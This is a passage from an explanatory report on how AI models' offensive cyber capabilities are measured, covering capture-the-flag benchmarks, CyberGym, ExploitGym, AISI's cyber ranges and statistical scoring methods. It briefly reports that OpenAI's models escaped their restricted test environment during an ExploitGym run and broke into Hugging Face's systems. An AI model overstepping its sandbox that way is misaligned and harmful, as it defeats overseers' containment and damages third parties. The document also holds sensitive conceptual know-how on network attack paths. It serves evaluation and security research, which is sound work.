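Shao and colleagues also compared the models with the human teams in the original contests. Claude 3 scored 1,500 points in the 2022 final, above the human median of 1,321, and nothing in the 2023 final. Zhang and colleagues point out that the 2023 contest took place after the model's training data ends, which suggests that the model may have seen solutions to the older challenges. Shao and colleagues attribute the uneven scores to task difficulty and randomness. Individual challenges were worth up to 500 points,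 so a few lucky solutions could also produce a score of 1,500.

### When every model solves everything

Within two years, Cybench went from too hard to too easy. *Section 3*, an online summary of Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the success rates of single attempts on 35 of the 40 tasks. (A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model.) Anthropic left out the other five because of limits in its infrastructure. The summary's page on Cybench adds the number of trials:

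| Model | Single-attempt success | Trials per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 30 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100% | 10 |

These figures are not strictly comparable with the 17.5 per cent of 2024, when agents had 15 rounds and a memory of only three exchanges. But the five missing tasks cannot explain the whole change. If Claude Opus 4.6 had failed all five every time, it would still have solved 87.5 per cent of the full set.

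A benchmark on which two models score 100 per cent cannot show which is better, and Anthropic no longer considers Cybench informative enough about its strongest models. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, some people thought in 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was as good at attacking software as Mythos Preview, partly because both scored near the maximum on the benchmarks first used to compare them. Newer benchmarks showed a large gap in their ability to develop exploits, the programs or inputs that turn a vulnerability into an attack.

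The high scores may partly reflect recall of published solutions, but results from live contests suggest that recall is not the main reason for them. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered GPT-5 in elite contests with new challenges. In one of the hardest contests of the year, it came 25th, ahead of 93 per cent of human competitors and between the teams ranked third and seventh in the world.

Harder CTF tasks can still separate some models. On the expert-level tasks of the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 solved 71.4 per cent and GPT-5.4 52.4 per cent. Mythos Preview solved 68.6 per cent, so even this set hardly distinguished the two leading models. Public sets separate models less well. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports a claim by the co-founder of Armadin, a company that sells AI-driven attack testing, that its agents had beaten every public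 cyber benchmark within four weeks. Armadin has a commercial interest in the claim, but published scores on Cybench also support it.

### CyberGym and the demonstrated crash

Evaluators responded by building tasks from vulnerabilities already found in widely used software. These programs contain no planted flags, so the agent proves success by producing an effect that a machine can detect. In *CyberGym* (2025), Wang, Shi and colleagues collected 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 projects. Nearly all the information came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds huge numbers of random inputs to open-source programs and records the ones that cause crashes.

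The flaws concern memory safety, meaning that a program reads or writes memory it should not touch. In the standard task, the agent receives a short description of the flaw and the program's source code, which may run to millions of lines. It has to create an input that triggers the flaw. The evaluator runs this input on the program as it was before the repair and as it was afterwards. Both copies contain sanitizers, which are built-in checks that stop the program when it misuses memory. The input x passes if it crashes the first version and not the second:

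pass(x) = 1 if x crashes the old version and does not crash the repaired version, and 0 otherwise.

The second run excludes inputs that crash the program for an unrelated reason. CyberGym also has four levels of information. At level 0, the agent sees only the code and has to find a flaw itself. Level 1, the standard task, adds the description. Level 2 adds a report of the original crash, including its location in the code, and level 3 adds the repair. Level 3 resembles the position of an attacker who studies a security update to attack people who have not installed it.

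The first results were similar to Cybench's. Claude Sonnet 4 reproduced 17.9 per cent of the vulnerabilities, and GPT-5's rate rose from 7.7 to 22.0 per cent when it could reason at length before acting. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report. The agents also discovered 34 previously unreported vulnerabilities.

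By June 2026, models were nearing the maximum score on CyberGym. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* reports 85.6 per cent for GPT-5.5-Cyber, 83.8 per cent for Mythos 5 and 81.8 per cent for GPT-5.5. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty about what a pass means. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) checked all 1,507 tasks and found that in 338 of them (22.4 per cent), the description, the repair or the program versions did not match the original crash.

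They also examined one complete run by GLM-5.3, an open model, which passed 1,286 tasks. In 89 of these, they judged that the input had triggered a different flaw, and in 10 the evidence was insufficient. Counting only confirmed hits lowers the score:

1,286 / 1,507 = 85.3%
(1,286 − 89 − 10) / 1,507 = 78.8%

In one case, the intended flaw was in code that reads one part of a font file. The model's input crashed the code for another part, but the input passed because the repair happened to fix both flaws. Conversely, if a repair was incomplete, an input that triggers the right flaw may crash both versions and fail. Ding and Wu relied largely on language models for their judgements and say that these need independent validation. But the correction of 6.5 points for a single model is larger than the spread of the three leading scores, so CyberGym gives little basis for ranking those models.

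*CyberGym-E2E* (2026) has 920 tasks that require an agent to find a flaw, prove it with an input and write a repair. The programs have a median of 613,227 lines of code. Many of the old vulnerabilities need operating systems from around 2016, on which current agents cannot run, so packaging the software is a problem, as it is in CTFs, but on a larger scale.

### ExploitGym and unauthorised control

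A crash proves that a flaw exists, but an attacker usually wants more. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) starts where CyberGym stops. It gives the agent an input that already triggers the flaw, along with the source code and a description, and the agent has to use that input to take control of the program. Of the 898 tasks, 520 come from ordinary programs, 185 from V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and 193 from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

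ExploitGym still uses a flag to show that the agent has gained control. The environment generates a new flag for each target and puts it where only code running with forbidden privileges can read it. A second language-model agent then reads the record of the attempt and decides whether the first agent used the assigned vulnerability.

Each agent had one two-hour attempt per task, with the usual protections off. Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful attacks with the protections on.

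| Model | Flags | Successes with the assigned flaw | Successes with protections on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |

Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 17.5 per cent of the tasks, the same share of Cybench that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved in 2024. The new set separates models that scored almost the same on Cybench. Claude Opus 4.6 matched Mythos Preview's perfect score there but solved less than a tenth as many of the new tasks. More time would widen the gap, because Opus 4.6 stopped improving after about 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still solving additional tasks when Wang and colleagues extended the limit to six hours.

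The comparison between the two leaders is less certain. GPT-5.5 did better on the kernel, with 22 successes to Mythos Preview's 12, and 8 to 3 with protections on. Mythos Preview also received adjusted instructions, and only one judge assessed its successes, while two assessed GPT-5.5's. When Wang and colleagues compared both judges with human experts on 58 attempts, the judge used for Mythos Preview wrongly accepted 2 of the 28 attacks that had exploited a different flaw, and the other judge made no errors.

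Between 17 and 64 per cent of each model's flags came from a flaw other than the assigned one. Sometimes the agent noticed a more useful weakness nearby. More rarely, it decided the assigned flaw was a dead end and searched for another. This lowers the agent's score when the exercise is meant to test one vulnerability, even though the result would be just as useful to an attacker.

A failure in ExploitGym is harder to interpret than one in Cybench, where a script proves that every task has a solution. ExploitGym lacks a known solution for some tasks, and some of its vulnerabilities may be impossible to exploit. All the models and runs together solved 239 tasks, so the number that can be solved is between 239 and 898. Some failures were refusals, as GPT-5.4 declined 36 tasks on safety grounds and GLM-5.1 declined 23. The developers had given Wang and colleagues access without the usual safety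 filters. When the researchers turned OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5, every attempt failed, and 88.2 per cent ended before the agent had used any tool. The scores therefore measure what the models can do without these filters, and an ordinary customer would get much less.

Later models score higher. Machine Heart reports OpenAI's June 2026 results as 39.5 per cent for GPT-5.5-Cyber and 25.95 per cent for GPT-5.5. The second figure is almost double what Wang and colleagues found for a model of the same name, so results from the two sources are not directly comparable. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed its Claude Opus 5 on ExploitGym. In Anthropic's own tests from July, according to SecurityWeek, Opus 5 found vulnerabilities at nearly the rate of Mythos 5 but was well behind at exploiting them, so a benchmark that only required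 a crash would have given the two models similar scores. Anthropic said it had avoided training Opus 5 directly on attack tasks.

Stronger agents are also harder to contain during a test. According to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026), OpenAI's models escaped their restricted environment during an ExploitGym run in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

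OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a smaller related benchmark that covers only V8, so the benchmark can no longer measure improvement. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* explains that ExploitBench supplies the known vulnerability, its repair and debugging tools, and combines the results of five attempts per vulnerability. The model may also have seen some of these published flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a new internal set from 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. Testing on recent vulnerabilities reduces the risk of recall, but with only 20 from those three months, each one accounts for 5 percentage points of a success rate.

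## Cyber ranges in which the prize is a protected machine

ExploitGym's tasks end when the agent takes control of one program. An intruder in a company network usually wants something on a machine further in, such as a customer database, and has to go through other machines to reach it. A cyber range recreates this kind of network with real operating systems and software. As in Microsoft's toy network, the agent tries to take control of valuable nodes, but the designer of a range seldom assigns every node a numerical value. Instead, the designer picks one protected machine or account as the target, and the agent has to prove that it reached it.

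Companies that sell tests of live networks set the same kind of goal. Customers of the security firm Novee name their "crown jewels", such as domain controllers and critical databases, and receive a map that shows whether each one was reached, according to Help Net Security's *Novee infrastructure pentesting maps whether an attacker can reach your crown jewels* (2026).

### Building a range

A range has the same parts as a simulated scenario, but each part has to work as it would in a company:

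| Part | In CyberBattleSim | In a range |
|---|---|---|
| Segments | Firewall rules in each node's entry | Routers and firewalls that pass or drop real traffic |
| Identities | Strings in the list that a node accepts | Accounts with passwords, group memberships and rights on other machines |
| Weaknesses | Entries with a precondition and a probability | Flawed programs and careless settings |
| Foothold | A switch that marks one node as owned | A machine with attack tools and a network connection |
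| Objective | A number of nodes or a total reward | A secret that the agent can read only after reaching the target |

Segments are sections of the network with controls on the traffic between them. They determine which machines the agent can contact from its current position, and so the order in which it has to attack them.

User accounts and their rights can connect machines that have no software flaws. Many companies manage these accounts with Active Directory, Microsoft's directory of users, computers and their rights. Accounts and machines under the same administration form a domain, and a forest is a group of one or more domains that trust each other automatically. An administrator of one forest has no rights in another unless somebody grants them. A designer can therefore put the office computers in one forest and the prize in another, so that the agent gains little from taking over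 the first unless it finds a connection to the second.

The weaknesses in a range are often misconfigurations. Help Net Security's article on Novee gives three examples: a password in a logon script, an administrator password that works on several machines, and a service account with more rights than it needs. Unlike in CyberBattleSim, the agent in a range has to work out for itself where such a password is valid.

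Designers can base the attack paths in a range on past work in real networks. *Turnkey Enterprise-Scale Capture the Flag Ranges*, a datasheet from the American security company SpecterOps, describes scenarios built from paths that the company's consultants used in clients' networks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) credits SpecterOps with designing and building the ranges for AISI's research on multi-step attacks, in a statement included in the company's *Cyber Ranges for AI*. SpecterOps also offers to run many copies of a range at once, which evaluators need because a test takes several runs and each has to start from an untouched network.

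Another way to specify the route is an attack tree, a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it below. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes a benchmark whose trees record the preconditions, dependencies and constraints of every step. Branches make a scenario easier to solve. If an agent would complete one branch in 50 per cent of attempts and another in 30 per cent, and the two are independent, it completes at least one in

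1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.3) = 65 per cent

of attempts, assuming it has time to try both. The designer can also change the foothold, for example by placing the agent outside the network, inside it without an account, or inside it as an ordinary employee. The farther in the agent starts, the less a success shows about its ability to break in.

### Ten layouts and two interfaces

MHBench, a set of multi-machine environments that Singer, Lucas and colleagues published in 2025, shows how a designer can vary a network's layout. Its first version had ten emulated networks with 25 to 50 hosts. One follows public accounts of the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax, and others use standard shapes such as a chain or a star. The shape alone changes how many moves an attacker needs. In a chain of 25 hosts, an attacker starting at one end needs 24 successive moves to reach the other, whereas in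 a star of the same size, no host is more than two moves from any other.

Singer and colleagues found that the agent's interface mattered even more. Leading models of the time could not carry out the attacks autonomously when they wrote their own commands, even with prompting methods from earlier research. The researchers then added Incalmo, a software layer that converts broad instructions, such as to scan a network or infect a host, into commands. With Incalmo, models achieved at least part of the goal in nine of the ten networks. Even some smaller models achieved the whole goal in five.

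Incalmo gives a model a menu of actions like CyberBattleSim's, but each choice runs real commands. The improvement suggests that the models could already plan much of an attack but failed at the details of carrying it out. An evaluator who had tested them only at the command line would have judged them nearly harmless to this kind of network, and that judgement would have stopped being true once somebody wrote software like Incalmo.

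Newer models need less help. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could copy all the simulated personal data out of the Equifax network with only a command line and standard tools. To find out how much an interface contributes, an evaluator has to change it while keeping the model and the network the same. Stormbreaker, a test system described by the US Department of Energy, supports such experiments by letting users vary components such as the prompts, tools or environment and measure the effect.

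### The Last Ones

The Last Ones, a cyber range from the AI Security Institute (AISI), simulates an attack on a company network. The agent has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). To reach the database, it has to explore the network, exploit weaknesses, steal credentials, move between hosts and reverse-engineer software. The route has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it.

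The agent works in a simple loop of reasoning and acting, using Kali Linux's tools and some additional security software. A run can use up to 100 million tokens, far more than a model can take in at once, so the scaffold condenses older parts of the record as the run continues.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of the model finished it in six of ten attempts. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports two successes in ten attempts, while the later Mythos article reports three.

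| Model | Runs and token limits | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 10 runs | 6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 10 runs, 100 million | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 runs | 2, later reported as 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 10 runs each, 100 million | 0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 runs to 10 million, 5 to 100 million | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex | 15 runs each to 10 million, 5 to 100 million | 0 |
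| Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o | 10 runs each, 10 million | 0 |

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a success rate. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable, their nine successes in 20 runs would still split six to three, or more unevenly, by chance about 37 per cent of the time. The table is therefore better evidence that some models can finish the range than of how the models rank.

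A zero in the table doesn't mean that a model made no progress. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, compared with 22 for the April version of Mythos Preview. Long routes turn small differences in reliability into large differences in complete solutions. If an agent had one try at each step and succeeded with probability p, its chance of finishing would be

Pr(all 32 steps) = p³²

This gives 27 per cent for p = 0.96 and 52 per cent for p = 0.98. Real agents can retry, and some steps are much harder than others, so the formula shows only how errors accumulate.

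The token limit also affects the results. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expects a higher limit would have raised its score. The two oldest models were limited to a tenth as many tokens, so their results are not strictly comparable with the rest.

An early obstacle can also keep a range from testing what an agent would do later. The April version of Mythos Preview failed AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which represents a site with industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its ability to attack industrial equipment went untested. The newer version solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

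AISI wrote in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the strongest models. It planned harder ranges with active monitoring, real-time response to attacks, and software that detects attacks on individual machines.

### Routes that nobody planted

The Last Ones has a planted route, which its designers can divide into steps for scoring. In a range without a planted route, the designer secures the network and specifies only where the agent starts and what it must reach. The agent cannot assume that a weakness exists, so success is stronger evidence that it can find its own way into a network.

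As in ExploitGym, though, a failure is harder to interpret. Suppose the designers think there is an even chance that a route exists, and that a capable agent would find an existing route in 80 per cent of attempts. After that agent fails once, the probability that no route exists rises to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 83 per cent

The designers have learned more from the failure about their network than about the agent. If they had planted a route, they would be certain that one existed, however often the agent failed.

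A network without planted weaknesses can still have accidental ones. AISI had several models examine its staging platform, a system for trying out changes before they go into normal use. One model found a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' work and data without any action by the victims. The attack combined five independent steps. AISI's engineers could follow it but found it unintuitive, and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Finding the attack cost less than £150 in tokens, out of less than £1,000 for the whole project.

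No scenario designer invented that route, so it is good evidence that a model can find real mistakes, but it comes from a single platform. In a built range, an evaluator can repeat the attack many times and test every model on the same network.

### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has no planted attack route. It represents a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, and the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, which quotes AISI's technical report. The range took five months to design, build and secure for testing.

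The network has three Active Directory forests: one for the company's general business, one for management and one for research and development. Its protections include these:

- Administrators use a dedicated workstation for sensitive tasks. This keeps their credentials off ordinary office machines, where an intruder is more likely to find them.
- Machines sign or encrypt internal traffic, which makes it harder for an attacker to alter messages or impersonate a sender.
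- Endpoint protection, software that runs on individual machines, detects and blocks malicious activity.
- Single sign-on lets people use one account for several services, so the company can control access centrally.

The agent started on a Kali Linux machine with a network connection but no account in any domain. It had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain and prove it by recovering the password hash of the domain's built-in Administrator account. A hash is a scrambled value that a system stores in place of a password, and Windows networks can often accept the hash alone as proof of identity. It makes a good flag because it is too long to guess directly.

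AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reported in December that both models had succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 12 of 12 runs | 11 of 11 completed runs | None |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | No solution |
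| Median cost | $168 | $429 | No solution |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens.

Several news reports gave the time as about five hours. That was the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median run took almost three times as long. Eleven runs in a row at GPT-6 Astra's median time would take nearly 20 days, so evaluators want several copies of a range.

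A model that succeeds in all 12 runs might still fail in others. If it solved the range 78 per cent of the time, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of a perfect record (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). But luck can't plausibly explain why the Astra models succeeded 23 times and an older model never did.

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. The agents received only the objective. According to the technical report, they designed experiments to test their hypotheses about the hardened services, combined what they had learned on different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. They analysed network protocols, operating system internals and cryptography.

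AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. Those ranges may have given models less reason to experiment, since an agent that can follow a planted route does not need to invent a technique. The new range may explain some of the change in behaviour, but it cannot explain all of the change in results, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy.

### How the conditions affected the result

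A mistake in the router's settings gave the agents more access at the start than AISI had intended. They were supposed to take over machines on the outer edge of the company's network before they could contact the protected systems inside. Instead, they could disguise their connections as internal traffic and reach protected services, and even the domain controllers, directly from the Kali machine. They still had no login credentials, but AISI describes the starting position as one of "assumed compromise". The runs therefore provide little evidence of whether the models could have broken in from outside.

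Nobody planted this mistake, and real companies make similar ones, so a model that notices and exploits one has shown a relevant skill. But the result no longer applies to the secure design that AISI and the NCSC had reviewed.

Other conditions also made the attack easier or harder than an attack on a real company:

| Condition | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| The router exposed internal systems | Easier, because the agent could skip the outer machines |
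| Some Windows protections were off | Easier, especially for stealing credentials |
| Nobody responded to alarms | Easier, because detection did not end the attack |
| Software updates dated from before September 2026 | Easier, if a later update repairs a flaw that the agent used |
| The models' safeguards were off | Easier than for an ordinary customer, whose requests the model may refuse |
| The network was small | Easier, because there was less to search |
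| There were no real users or neglected old systems | Harder, because the agent had fewer human mistakes to exploit |
| The internet was off | Harder, because the agent could not look anything up or download tools |

The missing Windows protections come from virtualization-based security, which guards secrets in an isolated part of the computer. These secrets include the credentials of people who have signed in. One component, Credential Guard, is meant to keep these credentials safe even when an attacker controls the rest of the machine. AISI turned virtualization-based security off in the range because it did not work well on Windows machines that were themselves virtual.

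The lack of responders may matter more. The endpoint protection could act automatically, but the company had no security operations centre, the team that watches for and investigates alarms. Such a team would have had time to disconnect a machine or reset an account during a median run of 15 hours. In April, AISI had planned to include a real-time response, but Zero Energy has only part of it.

Adding defenders would make the test more realistic but harder to repeat. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that assessments probably now need active defenders because agents have outgrown simpler settings. They add that such assessments cost much more to build and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. Two evaluators could get different scores for the same model on the same network because one had hired a better security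 team.

Zero Energy's objective is also narrow. Obtaining the administrator's hash shows that the agent could take control of the research domain, but the agent did not have to find the valuable research or copy it out. In The Last Ones, the agent had to obtain the protected data. Zero Energy also kept everything on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations use cloud services to manage accounts and store data. The range therefore does not test whether an agent that can cross three forests can also attack those services.

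AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This is reasonable as a claim about what the models can do, since a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide could improve their performance. But attacks on a real company could succeed less often, because the router mistake, the missing protections and the absence of responders all made success more likely in the range.

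In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, similarly says the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, and provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he says the range may be more secure than many live company networks. An agent that fails against a well-defended company could therefore still succeed against many others.

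Infosecurity Magazine also concludes that the Astra models are far more capable than Claude Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. This may well be true, but these results don't measure the difference. Mythos Preview was the first to solve The Last Ones, a different range, and AISI has yet to test other companies' models on Zero Energy.

Other tests also suggest that the new models have limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any challenges in the hardest category of FrontierCyber, a set of attacks on real software and hardware. It also reports average success rates on CyScenarioBench of 59 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

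AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of Zero Energy and to test agents starting both outside and inside the network. If a model succeeds only from the inside, the outer defences have stopped it. If it succeeds from both, the difference in time and cost will indicate how much those defences slow it down.

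## Scoring partial progress, effort and comparison with people

A run on Zero Energy is scored only on whether the agent recovers the administrator's hash, so very different runs can get the same score. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* points out that when two models both score zero on taking control of a program, one may have found and reproduced the vulnerability but failed to build an exploit, while the other never found the flaw. Successful runs can differ too. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, but the median costs Mathur reports differ by a factor of about two and a half.

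### Milestones along a route

An evaluator can divide the route to the goal into milestones and give credit for each one the agent reaches. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) does this for ten challenges on virtual machines. Its milestones come from writeups, which are players' published accounts of their solutions. The agent never sees the milestones, so they give it no hints, unlike Cybench's subtask questions.

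In preliminary tests, no agent obtained the final flag in any of the ten challenges, so counting only solved challenges would have given every agent a score of zero. In the main test, ten models reached on average between 5 per cent (Nemotron-3 Nano) and 35 per cent (GPT-5.1 Codex Max) of the milestones. The records also showed that some agents made the mistake of searching for the flag with an ordinary user's access, without trying to become administrator. The researchers left out models that cost more than $5 per million tokens of input or $10 per million of output, so 35 per cent is not the best that models could do in 2026.

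Somebody has to decide which milestones a run reached. People at first needed several hours per run for this, and later just under one. Al-Kaswan and colleagues measured how well two raters agreed with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The human raters averaged 0.78. The researchers then had one language model summarise each run and another judge the summary. The best of 12 pairings reached 0.72 against the human raters, which is probably slightly too high because the researchers chose that pairing using the same runs. With one of the three summarising models, every judge did worse than chance, apparently because the summaries lost or distorted the technical evidence.

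Milestones can also favour agents that follow the route the designer expected. Suppose the designer expects an agent to take a web server, find a password there, sign in to an office computer, become its administrator and finally take a database, which is the goal. Agent C completes the first four steps and gets stuck. Agent D takes the web server, notices that the database accepts connections from that server, and takes the database directly.

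| Score | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reached | No | Yes |
| Milestones on the expected route | 4/5 = 80% | 2/5 = 40% |
| Node values (web server 10, office computer 20, database 100) | 30/130 = 23% | 110/130 = 85% |

Agent D wins and gets half of C's milestone score. Al-Kaswan and colleagues acknowledge that a writeup may describe only one of several valid routes, though they saw no such case in the runs they checked by hand. They recommend a separate list of milestones for each route. An agent's score could then be its progress on whichever route it has followed furthest:

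score = max over all listed routes of (milestones reached / milestones on that route)

Milestones can give partial credit only for routes that somebody has thought of, so reaching the goal should earn full marks by any route. Their wording also affects how much freedom the agent has. *AutoPenBench* (2024) uses general descriptions of the commands that the agent must execute, and groups them into stages of an attack. Even so, a milestone such as "obtains a working password" leaves the agent more freedom than one that names a command.

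Node values avoid the problem because they depend on what the agent owns, not how it got there. But they give no credit for work between nodes, such as finding the password. The score also depends on the values the designer chose, as cumulative reward does in a simulation.

Any average can also hide one serious mistake. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) scores agents on a checklist and leaves out items that the evidence cannot settle:

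score = satisfied items / (satisfied items + violated items)

If an agent satisfies 15 items and violates one, and four are undecided, it scores 15/16, or 94 per cent, because the score excludes undecided items. But if the violated item was "stays within scope", a company would not want the agent on its network. The paper therefore reports separately whether a run had any violations and how much evidence supports the score.

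### Several attempts and small samples

An attacker who can retry needs only one success. If an evaluator has recorded c successes in n runs, the usual estimate of the chance of at least one success in k attempts, known as pass@k, is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k runs that contain only failures. GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. For one attempt, the formula gives 1 − 7/10, or 30 per cent. For five, it gives

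1 − C(7, 5) / C(10, 5) = 1 − 21/252 = 92 per cent

A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, gives 83 per cent for p = 0.3. This would be exact if the true success rate were 30 per cent, but when p is estimated from a few runs, the result is too low on average. The counting formula corrects for this. Both formulas assume that attempts are independent and start from the same state, so neither applies when a company locks the attacker out after the first failure.

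Allowing more attempts can raise a score greatly. A newsletter by Doroshenko lists GPT-5.5 at 96.3 per cent on OpenAI's professional CTF tasks, with 12 attempts per task, and at 93.1 per cent with a single attempt on CVE-Bench, a set of web vulnerabilities. If all the CTF tasks were equally hard, a model with a 24 per cent chance of solving a task on each attempt would score 96.3 per cent with 12 attempts.

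Tasks are rarely equally hard, so an evaluator has to apply the formula to each task and then average the results. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports OpenAI's figures for SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering, where GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9 per cent of tasks on the first attempt. Applying the formula to that average predicts 96 per cent within four attempts. The reported figure is 68.7 per cent, because the model solved some tasks easily and others hardly ever.

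The Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, gives a range of plausible success rates for a small number of runs. For an observed rate p in n runs, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. For 3 successes in 10 runs, this is (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11 to 60 per cent. The familiar margin of error, p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for small samples. After 0 successes in 10 runs, it gives a margin of zero, as if the evaluator had proved that the model can never succeed.

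| Result | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
| 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |
| 30 of 100 | 22% to 40% |

A model with three successes in ten runs is therefore not clearly better than one with none. If the two were equally capable and had three successes between them in 20 runs, one model would get all three about 21 per cent of the time. The uncertainty also carries over to repeated attempts, since success rates of 11 and 60 per cent imply chances of roughly 43 and 99 per cent of at least one success in five attempts. Ten times as many runs would narrow the interval to less than 20 points, but few evaluators have time for a hundred runs on a range where each takes most of a day.

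### Tokens, steps and money

Every test stops the agent at some point, and the limit affects the score. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) allows 150 steps for breaking into a web application and 500 for attacks further inside a network, with two hours per task. Steps are a poor way to compare agents with different scaffolds, because one agent may run a single command in a step while another runs a whole program. Tokens are a better measure of effort, but using more of them doesn't guarantee more progress. In Al-Kaswan and colleagues' test, MiMo-V2 Flash used 58.1 million tokens on average and reached 20 per cent of milestones, while the leading model used 31.9 million.

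For a given model, though, a larger budget often helps. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. About 8 per cent of the tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. The success rate grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the budget:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

Each doubling of the budget therefore adds about the same number of percentage points, b. AISI suggests that a model with 5 per cent success at 2 million tokens might reach 30 per cent at 50 million. That increase in budget is 4.6 doublings, so each adds about 5.4 points. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt.

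Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes combining success and effort in one number, the expected cost per success:

cost per success = total cost of all runs / number of successes

This equals the average cost of a run divided by the success rate. Irregular gives two examples:

| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost of a run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a cryptographic method | 1.7% | $3.81 | $224 |
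| Lateral movement with a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $965 |

Even with a success rate of 1.7 per cent, the cost per success is $224, which many criminals can afford. Irregular says such a challenge should count as practically solved. This is reasonable for attackers who can try many targets and lose nothing by failing, but wrong for a spy with one well-guarded target, whose first failure may alert the defenders. If a model never succeeds, the cost per success cannot be calculated, so Irregular recommends stating how much the evaluator spent before giving up.

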